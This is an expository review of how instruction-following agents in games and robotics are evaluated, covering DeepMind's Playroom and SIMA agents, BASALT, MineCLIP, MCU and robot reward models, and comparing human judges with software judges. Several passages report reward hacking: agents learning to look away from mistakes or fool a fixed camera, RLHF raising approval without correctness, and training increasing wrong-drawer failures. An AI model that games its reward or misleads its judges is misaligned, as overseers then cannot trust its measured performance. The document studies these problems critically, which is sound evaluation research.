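The result also shows the danger of training on a test. Among earlier agents, probe scores had at least roughly predicted live scores, but once an agent had trained directly on the probe tasks, a high probe score no longer meant that people would be satisfied with the agent.

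### Are the human ratings still trustworthy?

The same could have happened to the human scores. The agent was trained with a reward model fitted to verdicts similar to the final judges', though not to the final verdicts themselves. If judges tend to overlook a certain fault, the reward model will learn not to penalise it, training won't teach the agent to avoid it, and the final judges will probably miss it too.

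The 162 scenarios offer little protection against this, because people judged them from recordings, much as they did when making the training marks. The training recordings showed judges what the solver saw, so an agent could learn to look away from its mistakes. The robot hand in *AI Finds A Way* similarly learned to fool a fixed camera.

Live play is a better test because the setter has a separate view of the room, knows what the request meant and can base the next request on what the agent has just done. The replayed setters in training could do none of this. But live setters may still share the other judges' tastes, and they weren't trying to make the agent fail.

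The best evidence against a shared bias comes from the six probe tasks. This agent had not trained on them, and programs scored them, so it could not raise its scores by impressing human judges. It beat the cloned agent on all six. On the Position task, where further cloning had stopped helping, reinforcement learning from human judgements roughly doubled the success rate. Training on the programs' scores, by contrast, did not produce an agent that people rated well.

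This makes it likely that much of the improvement was real, at least for simple physical tasks. It is weaker evidence about the quality of a triangle made of cushions.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on feedback raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that in the question-answering experiment, the software cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions about them were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the stories. When they fixed these problems and some smaller ones in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not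 repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

A reward model that lacks the information to check an answer can only reward it for sounding right. DeepMind's reward model received the images and the dialogue, so it was better able to check answers, but it would still have had trouble with events outside the solver's view.

A real improvement in an agent's success rate can hide an increase in one kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward model to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When they instead rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer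 failures hardly changed.

This happened because the untrained robot achieved almost nothing in most of its failures, and these scored very low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training made it more common. A success rate doesn't show this because it counts all failures alike.

DeepMind told its judges to mark a wrong object as a mistake, which should have helped. In live play, the agent's failures totalled 11 percent, so no fault the setters noticed can have been very common. On the hard scenarios, a breakdown of the failures before and after training would show whether any kind had increased.

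Better agents are only indirect evidence about the reward model. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that an agent's performance also depends on the learning algorithm and the control system. They tested 27 systems for evaluating robots on 1,117 videos. The best could rank complete attempts well enough to select good ones, but moment-by-moment scores tended to track how far an attempt had progressed more closely than whether it met the task's conditions. DeepMind's method relies on moment-by-moment scores, so it is exposed to this weakness.

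### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training recordings. As the agent improves, it does things that no judge has marked, so the team tested whether repeating the whole process would help. The team chose one kind of request, building a tower, and let setters decide details such as which objects to use and where.

People first played 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, and judges' marks on these trained a reward model and then a new agent. People played another 66,000 episodes with that agent. The team added the new marks to the old ones, retrained the reward model and trained a second agent, starting again from the cloned one. DeepMind published the success rates on a separate set of tower scenarios in *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022):

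| Builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second agent outperformed average human players, who were using a game interface. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, expert players scored close to 100 percent on the original scenarios, far above the human average. Of the 100 human failures the team reviewed, 19 involved clumsiness or inattention and 13 came from running out of time. Both problems are likely when stacking objects, which gives a fast, steady agent an advantage.

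The second round may have helped because the new recordings showed the improved agent's own mistakes, or because the reward model had more than twice as much data. Collecting another 66,000 recordings of the original cloned agent instead would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Two rounds are also too few to show where the improvement stops. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The models exploited errors in their reward less with each round but never stopped completely, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Combining the data from all rounds worked best and restarting from the original model was a safe choice, and DeepMind had done both.

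## SIMA: human judges in commercial video games

In 2024 DeepMind moved from the Playhouse, its own environment, to games made by other companies. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) describes SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), a single agent that follows typed instructions in several different games. The games include the planet-exploration game No Man's Sky, the Viking survival game Valheim, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a goat that wreaks havoc.

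SIMA sees only the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse, and the game doesn't pause while it chooses an action. It learned by behavioural cloning from human play, mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Its successor, SIMA 2, came out in November 2025 and is built on DeepMind's Gemini language model.

### Why the scores are mixed

In DeepMind's own worlds, a program can check whether an agent completed the task "lift the green cube" by reading the cube's position. Commercial games also track their objects, but they generally don't give outside programs access to that information.

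No Man's Sky and Valheim display a lot of text, including messages when the player collects something, so in 2024 the researchers used software that reads text in images to score tasks such as mining carbon or gathering wood. But many games display little text, and no game shows a message when the player has carried out an instruction like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". People had to judge the remaining tasks by watching recordings, which was the slowest and most expensive method.

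The alternative that took the fewest resources was to measure how well an agent predicted human actions, but this was again a poor guide to its performance, except on the most basic skills.

By 2025 the researchers had written on-screen checks for eight games, some of which also used the colours of pixels or the agent's key presses. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) lists these scoring methods:

| World | Internal state | On-screen checks | Human judges |
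|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Lab, Playhouse, WorldLab (DeepMind's own) | Yes | – | – |
| MineDojo (a set of Minecraft tasks for research) | Yes | – | – |
| Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim, Wobbly Life | – | Yes | Yes |
| ASKA, Space Engineers | – | Yes | – |

### Expert judges and a strict rule

The judges in 2024 had each played the relevant game for at least 16 hours, often over several weeks. This was a much higher standard than the short quiz that BASALT's crowd workers had to pass in 2022. It was probably necessary, because someone who has never played No Man's Sky can't tell whether the agent has used the "analysis visor".

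Five judges typically rated each recording. DeepMind does not specify in either report how it combined their ratings into one result. The method hardly matters for clear cases, because if each judge is independently right 90 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 99 percent of the time. It matters more for borderline cases. If 60 percent of judges would accept an attempt, a majority vote passes it about 68 percent of the time, while averaging the ratings gives it an expected score of 0.6.

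As in BASALT, more ratings of the same video don't show how the agent would do on another attempt. In the commercial games, each trained copy of the 2024 agent attempted each task only once.

Abi Raad and colleagues told judges to fail an attempt if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. The rule makes sense for short instructions, which an agent can satisfy by accident. For example, an agent that presses every key will eventually jump. The judges in the Playroom had no such rule.

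However, the rule can fail attempts that would have satisfied the person asking. One human player, told to recharge a mining beam, first opened the starship menu. Most people making that request would probably not have minded. The score therefore measures both how directly a player carries out an instruction and whether the player does what was wanted.

The researchers also had to make sure the agent needed the instruction. If the scene contains a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, an agent can guess what to do without it. So the researchers tried to choose starting points that allowed many different actions, and ideally to test several instructions from the same saved game.

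### The 2024 results

The first version of the test had 1,485 tasks in seven worlds. To compare the agents with people, the researchers had experienced players attempt an additional set of No Man's Sky tasks. The judges who assessed the agents also assessed these players, without knowing that they were watching people.

The human players succeeded 60 percent of the time and SIMA 34 percent, or 57 percent of the human rate. A version of SIMA that never received the instructions succeeded 11 percent of the time by doing things that players often do. So SIMA was using the instructions, but some of the tasks could be passed without them.

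Abi Raad and colleagues published the success rates for individual games only in a chart. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives the rate for Goat Simulator 3 as 40 percent. Each game had its own tasks, so a higher rate in one game doesn't mean that SIMA was more skilled there. SIMA did better in the Playhouse and WorldLab, which are simpler, than in the commercial games. Fighting, using tools and building were among its weaker skills.

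Comparisons between agents on the same tasks are easier to interpret. SIMA did 67 percent better on average than agents each trained on only one of the worlds. An overly strict judge would lower both scores, so strictness is less of a problem here than when someone reads 34 percent as a measure of SIMA's usefulness.

### SIMA 2 and a harder test

For SIMA 2, the researchers added many more tasks and made the automatic checks stricter. The old checks passed an attempt as soon as the right text appeared, even if the agent had triggered it in passing. For many tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds. In some tasks the agent also fails if it takes too many actions after finishing, because it is hard to give a second instruction to an agent that doesn't notice it has finished the first.

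The new test also has many more sequences, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. This requirement lowers scores. If failures were independent, an agent that succeeds at 80 percent of single steps would complete only about 51 percent of three-step sequences.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of the new agent, therefore warns that the original SIMA's score is for a new and much more difficult set of tasks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the overall completion rates:

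| Player | Completion rate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | 31% |
| SIMA 2 | 65% |
| Human players | 71% |

SIMA 2 closed 85 percent of the gap between its predecessor's overall rate and people's. DeepMind has not published newer overall rates. As of August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the current version.

The SIMA Team charts the rates for each game, separating human-judged tasks from automatically scored ones. On the human-judged tasks, SIMA 2 did better than SIMA 1 in every game and came close to the human players in many of them. It was nearly as good as people at handling objects and interacting with things, but further behind at gathering resources and fighting.

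The agreement between the two kinds of score matters because SIMA 2, after imitating people, practised tasks with a program that checked for success and gave it a reward. It could have learned to satisfy such programs without getting better at following instructions, much as DeepMind's earlier agents did when they trained on the six probe tasks. But SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on the human-judged tasks too, so most of the improvement probably came from following instructions better.

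Without training on game actions, the standard Gemini models of the time did very badly on the automatic tests, which evidently required more than knowledge of games. Gemini Flash-Lite, the small model on which SIMA 2 is based, succeeded 3.2 percent of the time, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded 7.0 percent of the time.

### What "close to human" means here

The human players in 2025 knew the games well, but they had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection was slow or the controls were fiddly. Since a person who takes four seconds to open a menu has still done what was asked, the SIMA Team also measured people's success rate without a time limit, and treats that higher rate as an approximate upper bound. Removing the limit helped people most noticeably in fights and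 hunts, where SIMA 2 was already weak.

The conditions also differed for the sequences. People saw all the steps at once, so they could plan ahead. The agent received each new instruction only after completing the previous one, which gave it a clear signal that the step had succeeded.

The researchers compared SIMA 2 with beginners in two games it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. The beginners played video games but had never played either of these. The researchers gave them written instructions on the controls and counted only their first attempts, because players learned a game within two or three tasks. The beginners succeeded on about 32 percent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 percent of a sample of MineDojo tasks.

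According to the SIMA Team, SIMA 2 was approaching this level, and it beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In MineDojo, it succeeded at least some of the time at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 succeeded only at harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. This is good evidence that SIMA 2 can transfer skills to a new game, but a beginner's first attempt is a low standard because beginners soon improve. Programs scored both games, so the results don't show how human judges would have rated SIMA 2.

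SIMA 2 later improved at ASKA by practising alone. Gemini scored its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually it passed all of them. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, but Gemini also awarded the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. In a separate, more convincing test, an agent that had practised in ASKA took instructions from a person. It got much further into the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

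### How fuzzy were the instructions?

To choose the human-judged tasks in 2024, the researchers combined a list of common English verbs with verbs that came up while people played the games and tested the agents. They wrote instructions based on these verbs and paired each instruction with a saved game. This was a good way to cover a wide range of actions, not just those the agent was good at. The tasks ranged from "turn left" to taking a pitchfork from a person shovelling hay.

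But starting from verbs tends to produce instructions with a clear end. The SIMA Team gives 28 examples of the tasks in its 2025 test, including "lick a tire", "repair a wall" and "purchase a chair". None of the 28 requires the player to do something well or make something attractive, so a judge can answer yes or no without deciding how good the result is.

BASALT needed human judges because nobody could define a beautiful waterfall in code, even with full access to Minecraft's internal state, whereas SIMA needed them mostly because DeepMind lacked access to the games' internal state. With that access, a short program could probably detect whether the goat in Goat Simulator 3 had licked a tire. The spread of automatic checks from two commercial games to eight also suggests that success on many of these instructions was never very hard to define.

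Some of the 2024 tasks were harder to define. One asked the agent to compare the cost of crafting two items in No Man's Sky. The original SIMA could not write or speak, so a judge could see at most that it had looked at both recipes, and had to decide whether that counted as comparing them. Another task was to mark a spot with a pile of rocks, which had to be noticeable enough for someone to find again. Abi Raad and colleagues acknowledge that judges disagreed on the more ambiguous tasks.

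An agent that marks the spot with a tall cairn and one that marks it with three pebbles may both pass. SIMA 2's score of 65 percent therefore shows that it can usually carry out a short, clear instruction in a game it has trained on, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent could build a house that suits its village, as BASALT's players had to.

The success rates for SIMA 2 cover only tasks in which the agent acts on instructions. It can also hold a conversation, ask what an ambiguous request means, and report what it finds, but the SIMA Team illustrates these abilities only with examples. In one, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects in No Man's Sky were made of, and the agent walked over to one, read the text on the screen and replied that they were plants containing carbon.

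Longer tasks are not necessarily harder to score. In October 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 had finished Minecraft by killing its final dragon, after more than 27 hours of play. According to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026), the agents controlled their characters by writing programs and, unlike SIMA, did not look at the screen. This is far beyond anything in SIMA's tests, but it is easy to score because it only requires checking whether the dragon is dead.

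DeepMind's next project may be much harder to judge. Moufarek and Bolton describe plans to study agents in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which players form alliances, trade and negotiate. An agent may have to plan over months. Five experts cannot watch months of play in full, and they may well disagree about whether an alliance was a good idea.

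## Software judges tested against human ones

Human judging is slow, and researchers have to pay for it again with every new agent. Several groups have therefore built software judges, which take a recording and an instruction and return a verdict or a score. The program must determine what the instruction requires, find the relevant moments in the recording, and decide whether the result is good enough. It usually has less information than a person would, because researchers give it only a sample of the frames to save computing power.

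Researchers can test a software judge by comparing its verdicts on single episodes with human verdicts, or by checking whether it ranks agents in the same order as people do. A harder test is to train an agent to score well with the software and then ask people whether the agent has improved. A software judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Right about episodes, wrong about agents

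In this invented example, people and a software judge both assess 1,000 episodes from each of two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, according to people | 600 | 550 |
| Successes that the software passes | 540 | 495 |
| Failures, according to people | 400 | 450 |
| Failures that the software passes | 40 | 135 |
| Success rate, according to people | 60% | 55% |
| Success rate, according to the software | 58% | 63% |

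The software agrees with people on 85.5 percent of the episodes, but it scores B five points above A, while people score A five points above B. It passes the same share of both agents' successes, but it passes 30 percent of B's failures and only 10 percent of A's. Perhaps B often fails by putting the wrong toy on the bed, while A fails by leaving the bed empty. Judging more episodes would not correct this bias. If the software passed 10 percent of both agents' failures, it would score A at 58 percent and B at 54 percent, which matches the human ranking.

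DeepMind's first software judge for the Playroom seems to have had this kind of uneven error. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the judge received the setter's request and 32 frames, evenly spaced from the request to the end of the episode, and estimated the probability that the solver had succeeded. The researchers trained it on human verdicts about games between two people. They also trained it to detect when a recording had been paired with the wrong request, which improved its results by about 3 percent.

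Human judges had passed 93 percent of the human games with instructions, so a judge that passed everything would have looked very accurate. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, as they had for the human judges. A judge that passes everything scores 50 percent on this measure. The software scored 82 percent on human games but 62 percent on episodes of the best agent. Additional human judges averaged 90 percent across people and agents.

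The software was much better at predicting each agent's overall success rate. Its predictions accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the human-judged rates across a wide range of agents, and they were close to the true values.

These results are compatible only if the software made different errors with different agents. A balanced accuracy of 62 percent means that it passed successes only about 25 percentage points more often than failures. If its predicted success rate for the best agent was close to the human figure of about 57 percent, it must have passed roughly 68 percent of that agent's successes and 43 percent of its failures. For the agent without vision, which hardly ever succeeded, it could predict the success rate accurately only by passing almost no failures. The software may have been responding partly to how competent an agent looked, or the best agent's failures may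 have been near misses that were hard to recognise. In either case, it could tell a good agent from a poor one, but using it to choose between two good ones would be risky.

The software had also learned from human games, which ended soon after the solver succeeded, but an agent could succeed much earlier in the recording. A version for questions and answers did worse and predicted too many successes, probably because it had few wrong human answers to learn from. Du and colleagues later trained a general image-and-text model as a judge. Its accuracy was about 85 percent on familiar requests but only about 59 percent on new ones, where guessing would give 50.

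### When the judge also sets the reward

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, built a judge without collecting human verdicts for training. They trained their model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short YouTube clips of Minecraft, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. It takes 16 frames and an instruction, such as "dig a hole", and scores how well they match. To judge a whole episode, they averaged its scores. They then split the averages for all the test episodes into a high group and a low group, and set the pass mark halfway between the centres of the two groups.

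For each of four tasks, people assembled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. MineCLIP's F1 score for identifying the successes was between 97 and 100 out of 100. But a general image-and-text model with no Minecraft training scored 98 on the task of finding an ocean, so that task was a weak test.

MineCLIP did worse on more complicated tasks. On YouTube clips, the version that Fan and colleagues used as their judge scored 91 for building a fence, 79 for a farm and 64 for a house. If half of the test clips were failures, a judge that passed every clip would score 67, so MineCLIP may have been no better than that at recognising a house. BASALT's judges had to consider a house's style and location as well as recognise it.

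MineCLIP also supplied the only reward for training agents on the four original tasks, and then judged whether those agents had succeeded. By this measure, one agent laid carpet successfully in 98 percent of attempts. MineCLIP's agreement with people on the 200 selected episodes only partly supports that figure, because training pushes an agent towards whatever MineCLIP scores highly, which may include behaviour absent from those episodes. Gemini later had the same two roles when SIMA 2 practised in ASKA.

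Fan and colleagues could check MineCLIP more independently on eight other tasks, such as milking a cow, because a program could detect success. Agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well overall as agents trained on hand-written rewards. However, the program also rewarded the MineCLIP agents whenever they succeeded, so this doesn't show that MineCLIP's scores alone would have been enough.

The look of the video also affected MineCLIP. Its scores became much less reliable when agents jerked the camera during training in a way that YouTube players rarely do, so the researchers penalised jerky movement. Two agents that had built the same fence could therefore get different scores because of how they moved the camera.

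### Judging Minecraft with examples or written criteria

Researchers can train a software judge on human verdicts from the task itself. Milani and colleagues proposed this use for BEDD, whose 3,049 comparisons include answers to specific questions as well as overall verdicts. A model trained on them could predict which player took the better picture of a waterfall, as well as which player won. They did not train such a judge, so they give no figure for its agreement with people. They also added a fifth task, making a diamond shovel, which has a reward function, so researchers can check a method for learning rewards against an exact score.

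BEDD may be too small to train a reliable judge from scratch. With 17 players and 11 worlds, it has at most 187 different videos per task, though many appear in several comparisons. A model could learn to recognise GoUp's building routine and predict a win without assessing the house. Researchers could test for this by leaving some agents out of the training data and checking the model's predictions for them.

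Milani and colleagues also suggest much simpler measures for tracking an agent's progress. In the human demonstrations, players typically clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times while building a house. An agent that rarely clicks it is probably not building anything. But Milani and colleagues warn against training agents on such counts, because an agent could easily exploit them, for example by clicking at the sky.

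*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft benchmark with 3,452 basic tasks, uses an existing model as the judge instead of training one. In the version published in 2025, the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. It first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, correction of errors and creativity. For building a house, the progress criteria ask whether the agent made four walls, a roof and a door. GPT-4o then receives these criteria and every thirtieth frame of the video, about one frame every 1.5 seconds. It has to cite evidence from the video and grade the agent under each heading, from very poor (0) to excellent (1).

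To test these grades, Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert players each spend an hour comparing pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, and kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner. GPT-4o's average F1 for predicting the winner was 84, compared with 35 for MineCLIP. GPT-4o scored 100 on survival and exploration tasks, 85 on building, 73 on mining and 62 on crafting. The 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings reported in the study's abstract is the average F1 across the six headings. The F1 for progress alone was also 84.

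Leaving out pairs that people called a tie or considered equally bad makes the test easier. In BASALT 2022, 37 percent of comparisons were draws, and a judge that picks a winner in a draw adds noise to the ranking. Some of the MCU pairs also compare a human player with an agent, which should usually be an easy choice.

The players also rated single recordings, and these ratings are the best evidence for GPT-4o as a judge. Its progress grades correlated with human ratings at 0.78, while two people's ratings correlated at 0.83. For creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. However, the 227 ratings covered about 50 tasks, and some of the agreement may reflect differences between tasks. If everyone gives high marks for walking to a forest and low marks for building a snow golem, the correlation will be high even if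 the judge can't tell which of two attempts at a snow golem is better.

One of the benchmark's results is a reason for caution. On its waterfall task, a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained to obtain diamonds got the best progress score, 0.25, without receiving any instructions. STEVE-1, which received the task in words, scored 0.05, and GROOT, which received a video of a person doing the task, scored 0.15. Perhaps VPT sometimes poured its water by accident, or GPT-4o gave it credit for something irrelevant. There were only 30 attempts per agent, so people could have watched the videos to find out.

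### Robot videos in 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are probably better judges. Many recent tests of these models use robot videos instead of games. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest result in favour of software. It tested 22 models on rating a robot's progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 recordings, and compared their answers with ratings that people had checked. No model did well on every kind of task, but two small models that the researchers had trained to give these ratings came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones.

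Lee and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on recordings matters when an agent trains on a judge's scores. In three simulated tasks, agents generally did better when they trained with a more accurate judge (the correlation was 0.83). On a real robot, training with the larger of their two models worked better than training with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse than training with human rewards.

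The researchers created many of the failures in their recordings by taking a successful video and either changing the instruction or cutting off the end. A judge may more easily detect that a video of a robot lifting a cup doesn't match "open the drawer" than that a robot didn't quite open the drawer. Tian and colleagues found that altered recordings like these were a poor substitute for real failures.

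*RoboJudge* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of existing models. It uses model-generated videos of robots, so the judge also has to notice impossible events, such as an object changing shape. Before any special training, the best model's scores for physical realism correlated at 0.61 with human ratings. Models often missed faults in objects and in how the robot touched them, or judged that the robot had finished when the final state was wrong. Training on the task helped a lot, raising one small model's overall correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.70.

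In *RoboWorM* (2026), which also uses generated videos, two human judges gave exactly the same answer 54 percent of the time on physics and 56 percent on whether different camera views matched. So software that matched one person's exact answers about 55 percent of the time would agree with that person about as often as a second person does.

Having few human ratings also limits what a test can show. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) compares its judge with eight others on 50 human-rated samples. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.88, so two judges with fairly different scores may be equally good. *RoboAlign-R1* sensibly presents the comparison as a cross-check, not a replacement for human evaluation.

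### Which scores still need people

The case for software judges is strongest during development. On 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4o 8.1 times as cost-effective as people and 4.8 times as fast. A team could use a software judge after every change to its agent. This would have helped the BASALT 2021 teams, whose public leaderboard was too unreliable to guide them. A fixed version of a model also applies roughly the same standard each year, as long as the provider keeps it available, while BASALT's human judges changed between 2021 and 2022.

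Software is less suited to final scoring, partly because teams will have used it to choose what to submit. Suppose a team tries 50 versions of an agent and enters the one with the highest software score. It will tend to pick a version whose failures the software misses, even if it never trained an agent on the scores. Human judges who played no part in the choice can catch those failures. Milani and colleagues therefore want software to give quick feedback and early assessments, but BEDD's rules require people to do the final evaluation. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* also keeps live play with people as the final test.

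If a benchmark is meant to measure whether people think an agent did what they wanted, a software score is only a prediction of their verdicts, and researchers have to keep checking it against human verdicts as agents change. Human judges have biases too, and an agent trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those biases.

Researchers can combine human and software verdicts by having people check a random sample of each agent's episodes and using the average disagreement to correct the software's score. In the example at the start of this section, 200 human verdicts alone would give a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points for each agent. Adding the software's verdicts on a very large number of other episodes would reduce this to 2.2 points for A and 3.0 for B. Getting the same reduction from human verdicts alone would take about 280 more for A but only about 70 more for B. The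 software helps less with B because it is less accurate on B's episodes.

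## Live interaction compared with rating recordings

The table shows how each benchmark used people. A judge "could respond" if they could answer the agent, correct it or change the request while it was still acting.

| Benchmark | Who gave the instruction | Who judged | Could the judge respond? | Question to the judge | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT 2021 | Organisers, in writing | Contractors | No | Which of two agents did better, or a draw? | TrueSkill for each task, then an average of four tasks |
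| BASALT 2022 | Organisers, in writing | Crowd workers | No | The same, plus specific questions and a written reason | The same |
| IGLU 2021 | A person in an earlier dialogue | Three observers | No | Which of two agents responded better? | Share of votes |
| IGLU live games | The judge | The same person | Yes | Which of two agents was better, and why? | Count of wins |
| Playroom, replayed games | A recorded setter | Observers | No | Did the agent succeed? | Success rate, weighted by how common each prompt was |
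| Playroom, live games | A live setter | Observers, afterwards | No | Did the agent succeed? | Success rate |
| Playhouse, live games | A live setter | The setter | Yes | Did the agent succeed? | Success rate |
| Standardised Test Suite | A recorded setter | Observers | No | Did the agent succeed? | Success rate over all continuations |
| SIMA, commercial games | Researchers, in writing | Usually five expert players | No | Did the agent succeed? | Success rate (DeepMind has not said how it combined the five verdicts) |

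Only IGLU's live games and the Playhouse let the judge respond to the agent as it acted. In the Playroom's live games, a person interacted with the agent, but other people judged it. A test can therefore be live in two separate ways: a person reacts to the agent as it acts, and that same person judges whether it did what they wanted.

### What only a live partner can find out

In the Standardised Test Suite, the setter does nothing once the agent takes over. If the agent asks which of two lamps to fetch, nobody answers, and a judge can at most decide that the question was sensible. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* suggests cutting a recorded conversation into several scenarios, each starting one turn later than the last. But the agent would then continue from what a person had said rather than from its own previous answer, and the team doubts that this would realistically test a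 longer exchange.

The same goes for correction. IGLU's builder agents often got worse after the first few turns of a live game, which its automatic test could not detect.

A partner also finds out how much work it takes to use the agent. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people did five kinds of task with one of four language models of the time. In a quiz, people using OpenAI's TextDavinci sent it an average of 1.8 messages per question. People using Davinci, a version not trained to follow instructions, sent 2.7 and found it harder to use. Ease of use is also different from wanting to continue. In casual conversation, TextDavinci made more sense and seemed more human, but people were just as willing to keep talking to Davinci, possibly because its replies were more specific to what they had said.

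Researchers learn what judges experienced during a live interaction only if they ask. In the Playhouse, a setter who had to repeat a request three times could report only whether the agent had succeeded. IGLU's judges also wrote comments, which were more informative than their votes.

### People adapt to the agent

Live interaction also makes agents harder to compare, because people behave differently with different agents. Playhouse setters gave weaker agents easier requests, which makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is.

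Adaptation can also widen the gap. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked people to reproduce a picture by typing descriptions into an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts with a randomly chosen system, without knowing which one. People who got DALL-E 3 wrote descriptions 24 percent longer and produced pictures closer to the target than people who got the older DALL-E 2.

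The researchers then gave DALL-E 3 the descriptions that people had written for DALL-E 2. This produced only 51 percent of the improvement. The rest came from people writing differently for the better system. The longer descriptions made no detectable difference to DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail. (The split is imprecise, because the estimate for the effect of people's writing has a wide margin of error, and software measured how similar the pictures were.)

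Replaying old requests therefore separates the agent's improvement from its users' adaptation, but it can understate how much better a new agent would be in use. The whole improvement matters to someone deciding whether to switch to DALL-E 3, while a developer who wants to know the effect of a model change alone should look at the half that remains when the prompts stay the same.

The openings in the original Standardised Test Suite come from games between two people, so no agent has the advantage of requests written for it. However, the setters in those games had adapted to a human partner, and may have used wording that they would have simplified for any of the agents.

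People also adapt to an agent as they use it. In the quiz, participants gradually stopped phrasing their messages as questions. One person using Davinci found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. A score from someone's first ten minutes with an agent may therefore differ from the same person's score a week later, even if both are accurate. IGLU's live games measured something close to a first impression, since each judge played one game with each agent.

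In IGLU, the same judge gave both agents the same structure to build, so a strict judge or a difficult structure could not count against only one of them. But by the second game the judge had already described the structure once, and probably described it better the second time. Mohanty and colleagues randomised the order of the agents, so neither should benefit on average, although with only 45 pairs of games some imbalance may remain.

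### What recordings make possible

With recordings, researchers can start every agent from the same situation, hide which agent is which, and show the same attempt to several people. New judges can also watch the recordings years later, which is how Ryu and colleagues applied their success criteria to the BASALT agents of 2022.

Live evaluations can also hide the agent's identity, as IGLU did. Hiding whether the partner is a person is harder, because a setter may notice and then behave differently. SIMA's judges watched recordings, so they could not affect the player even if they guessed that it was human.

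Recordings also let researchers test the judges. DeepMind mixed in episodes whose correct verdicts it already knew, and found that judges' balanced accuracy was close to 90 percent. Researchers have no obvious way to test a live setter like this, since nobody knows beforehand whether the agent will succeed.

Slow agents can also be evaluated from recordings, because the simulated world can wait while an agent computes its next action. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half the speed that live play required, and the largest could not play live at all. Recordings can show whether a larger agent would be better if it were faster, but they hide a delay that would annoy a real user.

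### Judging what someone else wanted

The main disadvantage of rating recordings is that an observer has to work out what the person asking wanted. One solver in the Playroom lifted a keyboard, which fit the words of the request, but the setter had probably meant an aeroplane. Only the setter could have said whether the keyboard was the right object.

DeepMind's comparisons don't show how often this matters. In the Playroom, observers judged even the live games, and in the Playhouse, setters and observers judged different episodes. DeepMind could test the difference directly by having observers score recordings of live games that the setters had already judged.

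The closest evidence comes from studies of text systems. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started with 1,920 short conversations between people and four chatbots that were meant to be empathetic. Each person had acted out an assigned emotional situation and then rated the chatbot. Three observers then read each conversation and answered the same questions.

The observers' overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants'. The participants' ratings differed clearly among the chatbots and between happy and unhappy conversations, while the observers' ratings distinguished only one chatbot from the rest.

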